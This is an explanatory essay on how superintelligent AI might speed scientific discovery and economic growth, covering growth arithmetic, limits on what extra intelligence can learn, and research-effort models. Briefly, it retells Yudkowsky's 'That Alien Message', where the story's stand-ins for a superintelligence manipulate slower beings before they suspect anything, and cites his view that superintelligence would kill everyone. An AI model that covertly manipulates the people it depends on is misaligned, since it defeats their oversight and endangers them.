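# How much superintelligent AI would change science and economic output

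## What superintelligence is expected to do to science and output

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans or large organisations of humans at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists yet, and people who expect one disagree widely about how it would affect scientific discovery and the production of goods and services. Published estimates of what AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from 0.1 per cent to 30 per cent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The estimates differ partly because people disagree about the technology and partly because they use words such as "growth" and "progress" to mean different things.

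### Definitions of superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones. He called the resulting rapid acceleration of AI progress an intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. An earlier writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good valued the machine at a million times as much, or a "megakeynes", but was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative.

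In his short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured superintelligence against the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain". His 2014 book of the same name distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the book. A speed superintelligence does what a human does but faster, and the outside world seems very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and excels at work that can be divided into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence does things that humans cannot do in practice at any speed.

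*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets a higher standard. It requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are assumed to have only the technology of 2010, so that they cannot win by building a superintelligence first. The system must also do this across virtually all domains, which rules out AlphaFold (a program that predicts the shapes of proteins) and AlphaGo (a program that plays the board game Go). One copy of a machine that could outthink any single person might add little to a field that employs ten thousand. Organisations are a sensible comparison for science and output because they already do most research and production.

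AI in December 2026 is superhuman at many separate tasks but lacks the breadth that this definition requires. Genewein and colleagues list examples of what it has done. AI systems have proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up in finite time. They have also written a formal proof, which a computer can check step by step, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups. They have translated a 500,000-line program between programming languages in under two weeks, and have found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand Linux kernel flaws that would let a user gain unauthorized privileges. Today's models are still weak at learning continually from experience, handling very long contexts and planning robustly.

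### Three expectations

The oldest expectation is that superintelligence will make new discoveries. Bostrom called human brain power arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. He expected a superintelligence to remove that limit and quickly develop many kinds of theoretically possible technology, including medical nanotechnology, mind uploading and self-replicating space probes. He also expected it to solve philosophical problems. If experiments, money or institutions limit a field more than brain power does, extra brain power will speed it up less than Bostrom expected.

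Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*, expects economic growth of 30 per cent a year and beyond, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year", as *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes him. Such growth need not involve any new science. Genewein and colleagues describe a "cognitive industrialization" in which AI gets no cleverer but the cost of running it falls to a quarter each year, a rate they regard as conservative. Work that takes a billion dollars of computing today would then take about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under a thousand in ten. They also say the fall might be smaller, for example because more advanced systems may need much more computing, or because attackers and defenders in cybersecurity may use up the computing that becomes cheaper.

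Some writers disagree with both views and expect the effects to be smaller or slower than popular accounts suggest. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), the growth economist Charles Jones accepts that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and that growth may well accelerate, but he expects weak links to slow the acceleration. A weak link is an essential task that improves slowly and so limits the output of the whole. For example, a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had to work with in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because someone must still decide what to compute. In the working-paper version of the article (2026), Jones adds that growth accelerates only after the vast majority of the weak links have gone. The economics blog Conversable Economist summarizes its reading of Jones in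 the title of a 2026 post, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*.

Forecasts that AI will have a small effect are often confused with forecasts that its effect will come slowly. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US output by less than 2 per cent over ten years, a figure that Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast with growth of over 30 per cent a year. His forecast covers the next decade and AI as a whole, with or without superintelligence. Jones allows for an enormous effect that arrives late. Output could look much the same under either view for the first ten years.

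### Output and its ingredients

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, and gross world product is the same measure for the whole world. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, explains that gross world product also equals the number of people multiplied by their average income, because the money people spend on goods and services becomes someone's income. Output can double because people make twice as many things or make things worth twice as much.

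GDP leaves out most of what people do for themselves at home. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) note that GDP largely excludes household use of AI. Someone who gets sound legal advice from a free chatbot is better off, but GDP may fall if they would otherwise have paid a lawyer.

Economists trace output to labour, which is the work people do, and capital, which is the machines, buildings and computers they do it with. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and it is the usual measure of technology in growth economics. In the simplest version each input counts in proportion to its share of income. Labour's share today is about 60 per cent in the figures of Korinek and colleagues, which leaves 40 per cent for capital:

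growth of output ≈ growth of TFP + 0.4 × growth of capital + 0.6 × growth of labour

If capital grows by 3 per cent in a year, labour by 1 per cent and TFP by 1 per cent, output grows by about 2.8 per cent. Statisticians can't observe TFP directly, so they measure output, capital and labour, and attribute to TFP the growth in output that capital and labour don't explain. TFP growth therefore includes the effects of better management and measurement errors as well as new inventions, which makes it a poor measure of how many discoveries were made.

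AI blurs the division between capital and labour, because a computer that does a worker's job is counted as capital but has the effect of labour. Davidson imagines somebody handing out laptops a billion at a time. The first billion make workers more productive, but after ten billion the next batch does almost nothing, because there are too few workers to use them. If AI systems could use the laptops as well as people do, that limit would disappear. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review of the arguments by the research group Epoch AI, says that labour is probably the only key input that a growing economy cannot readily scale up along with the others.

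### Growth rates, levels and the explosive threshold

Growth compounds, so output growing at a yearly rate g is (1 + g)^t times its starting level after t years, and it doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years. Income that grows by 4.7 per cent a year doubles in 15 years. At 16.6 per cent, about three and a half times that rate, it grows tenfold in the same time. At 30 per cent, it doubles in about 2.6 years.

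| Yearly growth | Years to double | Multiple after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.6 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2.0 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

Actual growth rates are near the top of the table. In October, the International Monetary Fund forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). US growth has held at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, according to Jones. Labour productivity (output per unit of labour) in the seven large rich economies of the G7 grew by only 0.6 per cent a year between 2014 and 2023, according to an OECD estimate quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026). Growth of 4.7 per cent a year for 15 years would be remarkable for a rich country, but few people would call it explosive.

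Davidson and Epoch AI both define explosive growth as growth in world output of about 30 per cent or more a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. Davidson points out that factories and households in Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to adopt electricity, and that at ten times the speed they would have taken seven years. He also says that a decade of such growth would bring a century of progress. This rounds up slightly, since ten years of growth at 30 per cent multiply output by 14, while a hundred years at 3 per cent multiply it by 19. The threshold is a convention, and growth of 18 per cent a year would fall short of it but still double world output about every four years.

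Many disagreements about AI and growth come from confusing the rate of growth with the level of output. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* converts a 7 per cent rise in output over ten years into 0.68 per cent of growth a year. If AI then adds nothing more, growth returns to its old trend and the economy stays 7 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. The effect of a lasting rise in the growth rate compounds. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), growth of 3.5 per cent instead of 2.5 per cent would make the US economy about 25 per cent larger by 2050, and the gap would keep widening. Some forecasts include both effects. One entry in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), Tom Cunningham's compendium, combines a one-off gain of 18 per cent spread over ten years with a sustained extra percentage point of growth.

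In the most extreme of the three scenarios in Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030 is 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI. That is the total gain up to 2030, but it is easy to mistake for an annual growth rate. Annual growth in that scenario reaches 15 per cent, half the threshold for explosive growth. Loose talk of "doublings" causes similar confusion. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* took this to mean growth of 100 per cent a year. Three doublings over the decade would need growth of only 23 per cent a year.

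### Capability, discovery and output

How capable AI becomes, how much it discovers and how much measured output rises are separate questions. People tend to overestimate how much the answer to one reveals about the others.

AI capability can grow faster than scientific discovery. Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Experiments that nobody can simulate precisely enough, such as those on living organisms or whole economies, must run in real time. Building things takes time and energy, observations are incomplete, and some problems are beyond any computer. They admit that nobody can tell from these limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

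Scientific discovery and economic output can each grow without much growth in the other. The Navier–Stokes proof, for example, has no obvious effect on GDP. A useful invention raises output only through diffusion, its adoption by people, firms and institutions. A country can also produce far more by making more of what it already knows how to make. Davidson allows that the world economy might grow ten times as fast as today while fundamental physics advances no faster. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 per cent by 2030, even in the scenario where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Nearly all of the extra output there comes from AI doing existing work. The researchers think their estimate of the gain from faster research is probably too low, because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

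AI could also become much more capable without output growing much faster. The economists surveyed in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expect AI in 2030 to be much more capable than today's, but expect US GDP and TFP to stay close to their historical trends. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. His main expectation, as quoted in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, is growth of 5 per cent a year until everyone dies, with nothing unusual in GDP before then.

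### What the evidence can settle

Conceptual arguments like Good's can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, and they often reveal a premise that people had overlooked. They can't show how fast change would happen, because "the machine could design a better machine" is true whether the next machine is 1 per cent better or ten times better. Physical calculations give numbers, but mostly for upper limits. Epoch AI estimates that the world could use a thousand times more energy than it does now and build towns on a hundred times more land, so a shortage of either is less likely to stop growth early. How quickly the world could reach those limits has to be calculated separately.

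Economic models turn assumptions about AI into paths for output, and they are good at showing which assumptions most affect the result. Korinek and colleagues run one set of equations with different inputs and get GDP gains by 2030 of 1.6, 8.3 and 32 per cent. They assign no probabilities to the three scenarios and state that these are not predictions. Users cannot learn from such a model which inputs are right. There are historical cases of growth speeding up and of technologies taking decades to spread, but they are few, the data for early centuries are poor, and none of the cases involved a machine that could do research.

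Observing present AI gives the firmest evidence of what has already happened, but these systems are not superintelligent, and early data fit more than one future. Korinek and colleagues note that the muted effects on jobs so far are what one would see either if AI were going to matter little or if an upheaval were just starting. Genewein and colleagues give a reason why this is hard to resolve early. AI speeds research up while rising difficulty slows it down, both at compounding rates, and the outcome depends on a difference between the two that is hard to measure at the beginning.

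Forecasters can weigh all of this together, and some have excellent records. Those records come from questions that resolved within a few years, in a world much like the present one, so they are better evidence of skill at forecasting GDP in 2030 than at forecasting an economy with superintelligence. Market prices reflect the beliefs of people who lose money when they are wrong, but the prices mix beliefs about growth with beliefs about risk, interest rates and which companies will keep the profits.

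## What greater intelligence could and could not find out

Facts are unknown for different reasons, though arguments for rapid scientific progress often treat them all as one problem that a clever enough machine would solve. Some follow from published data that nobody has put together. Others follow from axioms or known equations, but nobody has found the proof. Many will stay unknown until somebody makes a new observation, and some, such as the weather in London on a given day next year, are beyond any feasible computation.

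| Kind of fact | Example | What extra intelligence buys |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by existing data | Fish oil helps some people with Raynaud's syndrome | Far better candidates, most of which still need a test |
| Provable by reasoning | The Riemann hypothesis, unproved until 2026 | Nearly everything, up to the cost of the search |
| Needs new observation | Which theory of undiscovered particles is right | Fewer and better experiments |
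| No feasible computation predicts it | The weather on a given day next year | Very little |

Facts can move from one row to another. For example, biologists once needed a separate laboratory measurement to learn the shape of each protein, but AlphaFold now predicts many shapes from measurements of other proteins.

### Facts implied by existing data

In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, compared the titles of medical articles and found that fish oil might treat Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* recounts that patients tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump together, and that fish oil contains a fatty acid that reduces both problems. Specialists on Raynaud's knew about the blood and specialists on diet knew what fish oil does, but neither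 group followed the other's work.

Swanson called such facts "undiscovered public knowledge". Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, describes Swanson's method. If one set of articles links A with B, and a separate set links B with C, a researcher can propose that A affects C. Swanson used the method again to connect magnesium deficiency with migraine. Bekhuis warns that two sets of articles may share words by accident, and that researchers still have to test each proposed link by experiment.

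DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah ran that test for fish oil in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to capsules of fish oil or olive oil and timed how long the patients' fingers withstood cold before an attack. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 to 47 minutes in six weeks. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, 5 of 11 on fish oil stopped having attacks in the test, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease did not benefit. Swanson's reading had suggested that fish oil might work, but a trial was needed to suggest which patients it would help, and this one was very small.

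A computer can apply Swanson's method to the whole medical literature, but it finds far too many possible connections to test. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, processed 12.9 million article records and found nearly 11 million direct associations among about 113,000 terms. Some terms occur alongside almost everything, so almost any two terms share an intermediate. When Wren ranked terms by how many intermediates they shared with Raynaud's, fish oil came 1,025th. On a more refined measure, it came 1,512th. Vague terms such as "blood" and "females" tend to score well on the simple count and are easy to remove. But if even a tenth of the entries above fish oil deserved a trial the size of the 1989 one, those trials would need more than 3,000 patients.

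Extra intelligence would help a great deal with this sorting. A system that had read every article and understood each as a specialist does could discard most of the list and explain why the rest were plausible. It might still be unable to interest anyone in them. Fifteen years after the trial, Wren searched for work on fish oil and Raynaud's and found only five papers, three of which were about text mining.

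### Facts that reasoning can prove

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI in November 2026, required no new measurements of the world. Bostrom believed that brain power was the main limit on discovery in general, and this is most likely to be true in mathematics. Checking need not slow progress either, because a computer can verify a formal proof.

The limit here is the amount of computation required. A problem that consists of n yes-or-no choices has 2^n possible answers, so each extra choice doubles the work of checking them all. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The Sun's output for a year would power about 4 × 10⁵⁴ erasures. At one erasure per answer, checking every combination of 200 choices would take the Sun's output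 for more than 300,000 years.

Mathematicians hardly ever search this way. They look for structure that lets them skip nearly all the possibilities, and intelligence is largely the ability to find it. The limit therefore applies to problems that have no such structure, and nobody has a general way to identify those problems in advance. Some statements cannot be proved from the usual axioms.

A proof also establishes only what follows from its assumptions. The AI result on the forced Navier–Stokes equations is about the equations, and finding out how closely a real fluid obeys them in extreme conditions requires laboratory experiments.

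### General relativity from a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky believes that people learn only a tiny part of what they could from their observations. His story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars begin to change in brightness, one each second, and each change carries one bit of information. The changes stop after a month and a half, when 4,194,304 bits have arrived. Physicists study the pattern for ten years and are left with two theories. The bits may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or they may encode a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. Then a second picture arrives, and later a third, and people gradually work out the physics of the beings who sent them. Those beings think so slowly that humanity learns to manipulate them before they suspect anything.

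The humans in the story stand for a superintelligence and the slow aliens for us. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might consider Newton's theory more likely. Three frames are the fewest that can show acceleration, since two give only a speed. He accepts that each additional bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, but he thinks this limit is far above anything humans have achieved.

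The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that a few frames would fit too many theories to single out the right one. The physicist grants that a superintelligence could infer solid objects in three dimensions from two frames in which the apple turns slightly, and could soon conclude that the apple accelerates at a constant rate. After that, new frames mostly repeat the old ones. A 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on contains a lot of data but almost no information about the room.

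titotal then asks what a video of two falling apples would show about gravity. Newton's theory holds that the apples attract each other. For two apples of 100 grams, half a metre apart, the force is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. In a perfect vacuum each apple would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is a tenth of this, because the calculation leaves out the division by the apple's mass.) The video would show two objects falling side by side and ignoring each other, which looks like evidence against Newton. To save his theory, the machine would have to suppose that something off-screen is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view, with its centre millions of times farther away. It would be simpler to suppose that the camera sits in an accelerating spaceship, or that the ground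 pulls on everything equally.

Einstein's theory would be even harder to infer, because its predictions differ so little from Newton's in ordinary conditions. Astronomers needed a long record of precise observations to find that Mercury's orbit drifts from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century. At the end of the post, titotal reveals that the sample images of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made by programs that contain no law of gravitation.

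Part of this dispute is over what Yudkowsky claimed. He wrote that a machine would be considering general relativity, while titotal attacks the stronger claim that it would give the theory a decent probability. A mathematician can invent a theory without physical evidence, as Riemann did with the geometry that Einstein later used, but choosing the right theory takes evidence. Yudkowsky's own story shows this. After ten years of thought, a planet of geniuses has two leading theories, and the first 128 bits of the second picture, about two minutes of new data, rule one out.

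titotal also concedes that no real AI would be so short of data. It would start with the whole scientific literature and could ask for more. The practical question is how much existing archives still contain, and the apple can't answer that.

### How much evidence a choice between theories needs

Yudkowsky's limit turns into a simple formula. Suppose N hypotheses are equally likely. A perfectly reliable yes-or-no result that splits them evenly leaves N/2, a second leaves N/4, and after k results N/2^k remain. One is left when

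k = log₂ N

Singling out one hypothesis from a million takes about 20 bits of evidence, and singling out one from a billion takes about 30. It takes fewer bits on average if earlier knowledge makes some hypotheses more likely than others. A photograph contains millions of bits, enough to single out any theory that fits on a page if every bit were relevant to the question.

Most do not, and real tests also make mistakes. A test that gives the right answer with probability p provides at most

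1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A yes-or-no test that is right 90 per cent of the time provides at most 0.53 of a bit of information, so identifying the true hypothesis among a million equally likely ones takes at least 38 such tests on average. If the test is right only 60 per cent of the time, it provides at most 0.029 of a bit, and the minimum rises to nearly 700 tests. A test that would give the same result whichever hypothesis is true provides no information, no matter how often it is repeated.

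Extra intelligence can't lower the number of bits needed, but it can raise the number that each experiment yields. A researcher who tries a million possibilities one by one needs half a million trials on average, while one who can rule out half of the remaining possibilities with each trial needs 20. Often no trial can do this, because testing one drug, for example, reveals little about most other drugs. Researchers are held back by the difficulty of devising informative experiments and by the lack of equipment that some experiments need, and rarely by the formula itself. As titotal points out, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a special enclosure to keep out the wind when he measured the attraction between metal balls centuries ago.

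Early AI programs rediscovered textbook laws with help from researchers, who had arranged the data in tidy sets so that the patterns stood out, according to Quanta Magazine's *Machine Scientists Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* (2022). Later programs found new relationships in messier data, on subjects such as turbulence and dark matter.

A language model's memory of past discoveries can also be mistaken for insight. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to identify which of two rival accounts reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein reinterpreted equations that Lorentz already had. Across three historical episodes and two invented ones, the model was right 87 per cent of the time when the names were left in, but only 48 per cent, no better than guessing, when they were disguised. It scored 100 per cent on relativity in both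 cases, because that episode can be recognised from its algebra. The test covered only five episodes and used a small open model with 20 billion parameters, so it is better evidence of how such tests can mislead than of what the best systems can do.

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, raise the broader worry that the best-known successes of AI in science, such as AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, predict very well from huge data sets without stating any law. New physical theories have often started from few data, or from data that everyone misread, and somebody had to propose a new principle before there was anything to test. In July 2026 their table of discoveries had only a question mark under new mathematical frameworks for physics found by AI. They attribute this gap to what people have chosen to build, so it is weak evidence about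 what a superintelligence could do.

### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that thought alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium (2008), he imagines that somebody recognises a smarter-than-human AI in 2045, and says that "not much" would happen the next day. He was replying to a scenario in which the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, solves protein folding for artificial proteins in a few hours, orders some proteins by email, and two days later has a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

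Kelly objects that most of science is practical work. Nobody could discover how cells age by reading every published paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data. Getting that data requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulating a cell would not avoid the delay, because somebody would have to check the simulation against real cells, which would still age at their normal speed.

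One step in the scenario Kelly mocked now looks much less absurd. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins more accurately than people had managed in decades of trying, and it needs no new experiment for each one. But it learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so Kelly was right that a great deal of laboratory work had to come first, though he underestimated how much of it thinking could replace.

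Kelly's argument also proves less than its tone suggests. It is a strong case against expecting a cure for ageing within a week of the first superintelligence. But Kelly expects such a machine to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly, and nothing in the essay shows whether fifty years of work would shrink to forty or to five.

### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biology researcher, tries to put numbers on this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He assumes an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body but can direct people, robots and laboratory equipment. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Together, the copies might well meet Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence.

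Amodei applies the economic concept of marginal returns to intelligence. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful.

He lists five things that might:

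- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals, hardware and people respond when they respond, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists already have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people can now.
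- Laws, habits and governments get in the way, and a well-behaved AI would not override them.
- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing outruns light, and every erased bit costs energy.

Most of these limits are firm only in the short run, though AI could not get around physical laws. An AI could design a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help build the bigger collider. Amodei expects such limits to hold AI back heavily at first and less over time, as it finds ways around more of them.

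Amodei forecasts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He bases this on an estimate that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and he gives three reasons to think that talent limits them now. First, the same few people make them repeatedly. Second, many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but nobody turned it into a general editing tool for another 25 years. Third, many began as small, neglected projects, so huge budgets can't have been essential. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so an AI could pursue many at once.

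He limits his estimate to about a tenfold speedup because experiments take time and some can't start until others finish. He is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. He thinks even clinical trials would go much faster for drugs that work very well.

The reasons are suggestive, but they come from looking back at successes. Discoveries seem obvious and overdue once someone has made them, and nobody keeps a list of the small, neglected projects that led nowhere. The same people may succeed repeatedly because success brings them money and good students. The arithmetic also depends on how much of biology's progress comes from major discoveries. If exactly half does and the other half keeps its old pace, ten times as many major discoveries would make biology 5.5 times faster, and 5 to 10 years would bring 28 to 55 years of progress.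 Amodei thinks the other half mostly follows from the major discoveries, in which case it would speed up too.

Others think Amodei gives the obstacles too much weight. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, asks how anyone could be confident that a bottleneck is unavoidable when AI will put more thought into the problem than civilisation has ever put into anything. This is a fair reply to anyone who says a particular experiment can't be shortened, but it doesn't show that a shortcut exists. For some questions, it is hard to see how there could be one. For instance, Amodei expects the human lifespan to double, but admits in a footnote that nobody may be able to tell within his 5 to 10 years whether it has.

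### Chaos and computation without shortcuts

In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every T days, a starting error e₀ becomes e₀ × 2^(t/T) after t days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E. That happens after

T × log₂(E/e₀) days

If forecast errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend a useful forecast by about ten doublings (log₂ 1,000), or 20 days. Measurements a million times as precise extend it by 40 days. Forecasters would need instruments about 35 trillion times as precise to see another 90 days ahead. More computing power does not change this unless the measurements also improve.

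Weather may be even harder to predict. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz pointed out that the atmosphere contains motions of every size and that errors grow faster in the smaller ones. Finer measurements confine the initial error to smaller eddies, but it spreads from those to larger ones more quickly. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half the size turns over in about 63 per cent of the time. If halving the distance between weather stations first extends the useful forecast by one day, the next halving adds 0.63 of a day and the one after that 0.4, and no number of further halvings can bring the total gain above about 2.7 days. On this reasoning, no instrument could make daily forecasts useful beyond a certain limit, perhaps a couple of weeks ahead. Meteorologists still argue about how closely the real atmosphere fits the theory.

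Current forecasts fall short of that limit, so AI could still improve them. Shalyt and colleagues note that models such as GraphCast often beat the traditional method of solving the equations of fluid motion. Chaos also doesn't prevent us from predicting averages. We know that London will be warmer in July than in January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a given day next July.

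Amodei suspects that economies are a little like chaotic systems and so need mostly decentralised management. But the economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggested to him that companies such as Walmart and Uber are beginning to know enough to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could.

Systems can be hard to predict without being chaotic. Stephen Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* describes systems that are "computationally irreducible", which means that the only way to learn what they will do is to work through every step. Even a superintelligent AI could not find a shortcut. Faster hardware helps more with these systems than with chaotic ones, because a machine a thousand times faster gets through a thousand times as many steps. But when a physical system runs faster than any simulation of it, as large numbers of interacting molecules do, an experiment may be the fastest way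 to get the answer.

Wolfram observes that much of science and technology has grown up around the things that do have shortcuts. Engineers can keep choosing such things. The designer of an aircraft wing needs to know the average lift but not the path of each eddy, and if one design behaves unpredictably, there is usually another to use instead. Medical researchers have less choice because they have to work with the bodies people already have.

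## How much faster research could go

Amodei based his estimate of a tenfold speedup for biology on the field's past discoveries. Another approach is to measure how much research effort it has taken to keep technology improving, then estimate how quickly AI could add to that effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) take this approach in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and conclude that a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, starting soon after AI systems can do as much research as people.

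### Ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, is the main source of evidence on past research effort. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of its results, the effective number of researchers rose roughly twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while technology improved at about the same yearly rate. Almost every field that economists have studied shows the same pattern. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work.

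Economists describe this with an equation for the growth rate of a technology:

growth rate of A = constant × S^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the level of the technology and S is the research effort spent on it. The exponent β measures diminishing returns, so a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly as the technology advances. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, and less than doubles it if λ is lower.

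With λ set to 1, Bloom and his co-authors estimate β at 3.1 for the economy as a whole. Technology can then grow at a steady rate only if research effort grows 3.1 times as fast. The returns to research, r, are 1 ÷ 3.1, or about 0.32. Doubling all the research ever done on a technology therefore raises its level by only 25 per cent, and doubling its level takes 8.6 times the cumulative research.

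Research effort has been growing by about 4 per cent a year, which gives technology growth of 4 ÷ 3.1, or about 1.3 per cent. For technology to keep growing ten times as fast, research effort would have to keep growing by about 40 per cent a year.

A single jump in research effort does much less. Suppose effort rises tenfold overnight and then goes back to growing by 4 per cent a year. Technology improves ten times as fast at first, but the rate of improvement halves in about three years. The first decade yields about 44 years of ordinary progress. In the long run, the technology reaches 10^(1/3.1), or 2.1, times the level it would have reached without the jump, and its growth rate returns to 1.3 per cent a year.

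### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75 to allow for duplicated work. This lowers the estimate of β to 2.4, because some of the apparent difficulty of finding ideas now counts as duplication. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology then grows by 1.25 per cent a year, which multiplies its level by about 3.5 over a century. They then calculate how much effort would achieve the same increase in ten years.

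Making progress ten times as fast takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times the effort. Keeping up that pace requires effort to grow by 40 per cent a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. Together, these increases multiply effort by about 620. In practice, effort would rise smoothly rather than jump at the start, and a smooth rise has to go somewhat further. Effort must therefore roughly double every year, for a thousandfold rise over the decade.

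AI might provide the faster growth in research effort that human researchers will not. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of people, working remotely, who could make the same contribution. Each year, companies add enough chips to run about 2.5 times as many AI systems, and the cost of running a system of a given ability falls about tenfold. For example, the price of matching GPT-3.5, released in late 2022, on a broad test of knowledge fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens (pieces of words) in less than three years. Together, these two trends multiply AI research effort by about 25 each year.

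That growth would make parity, the point at which AI contributes as much research effort as all human researchers, arrive suddenly. AI would add only 4 per cent to human effort a year before parity, but would contribute 25 times as much as people do a year after it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and possible well within one. In their conservative case, training runs stop growing at parity, and AI effort then rises only fivefold a year.

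| Research effort | Growth per year | Rise over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 4% | 1.5 times |
| Needed for a century in a decade | about 100% | about 1,000 times |
| Needed, with an allowance for experiments | about 150% | 10,000 times |
| AI after parity, conservative case | 5 times | 10 million times |
| AI after parity, aggressive case | 25 times | 100 trillion times |

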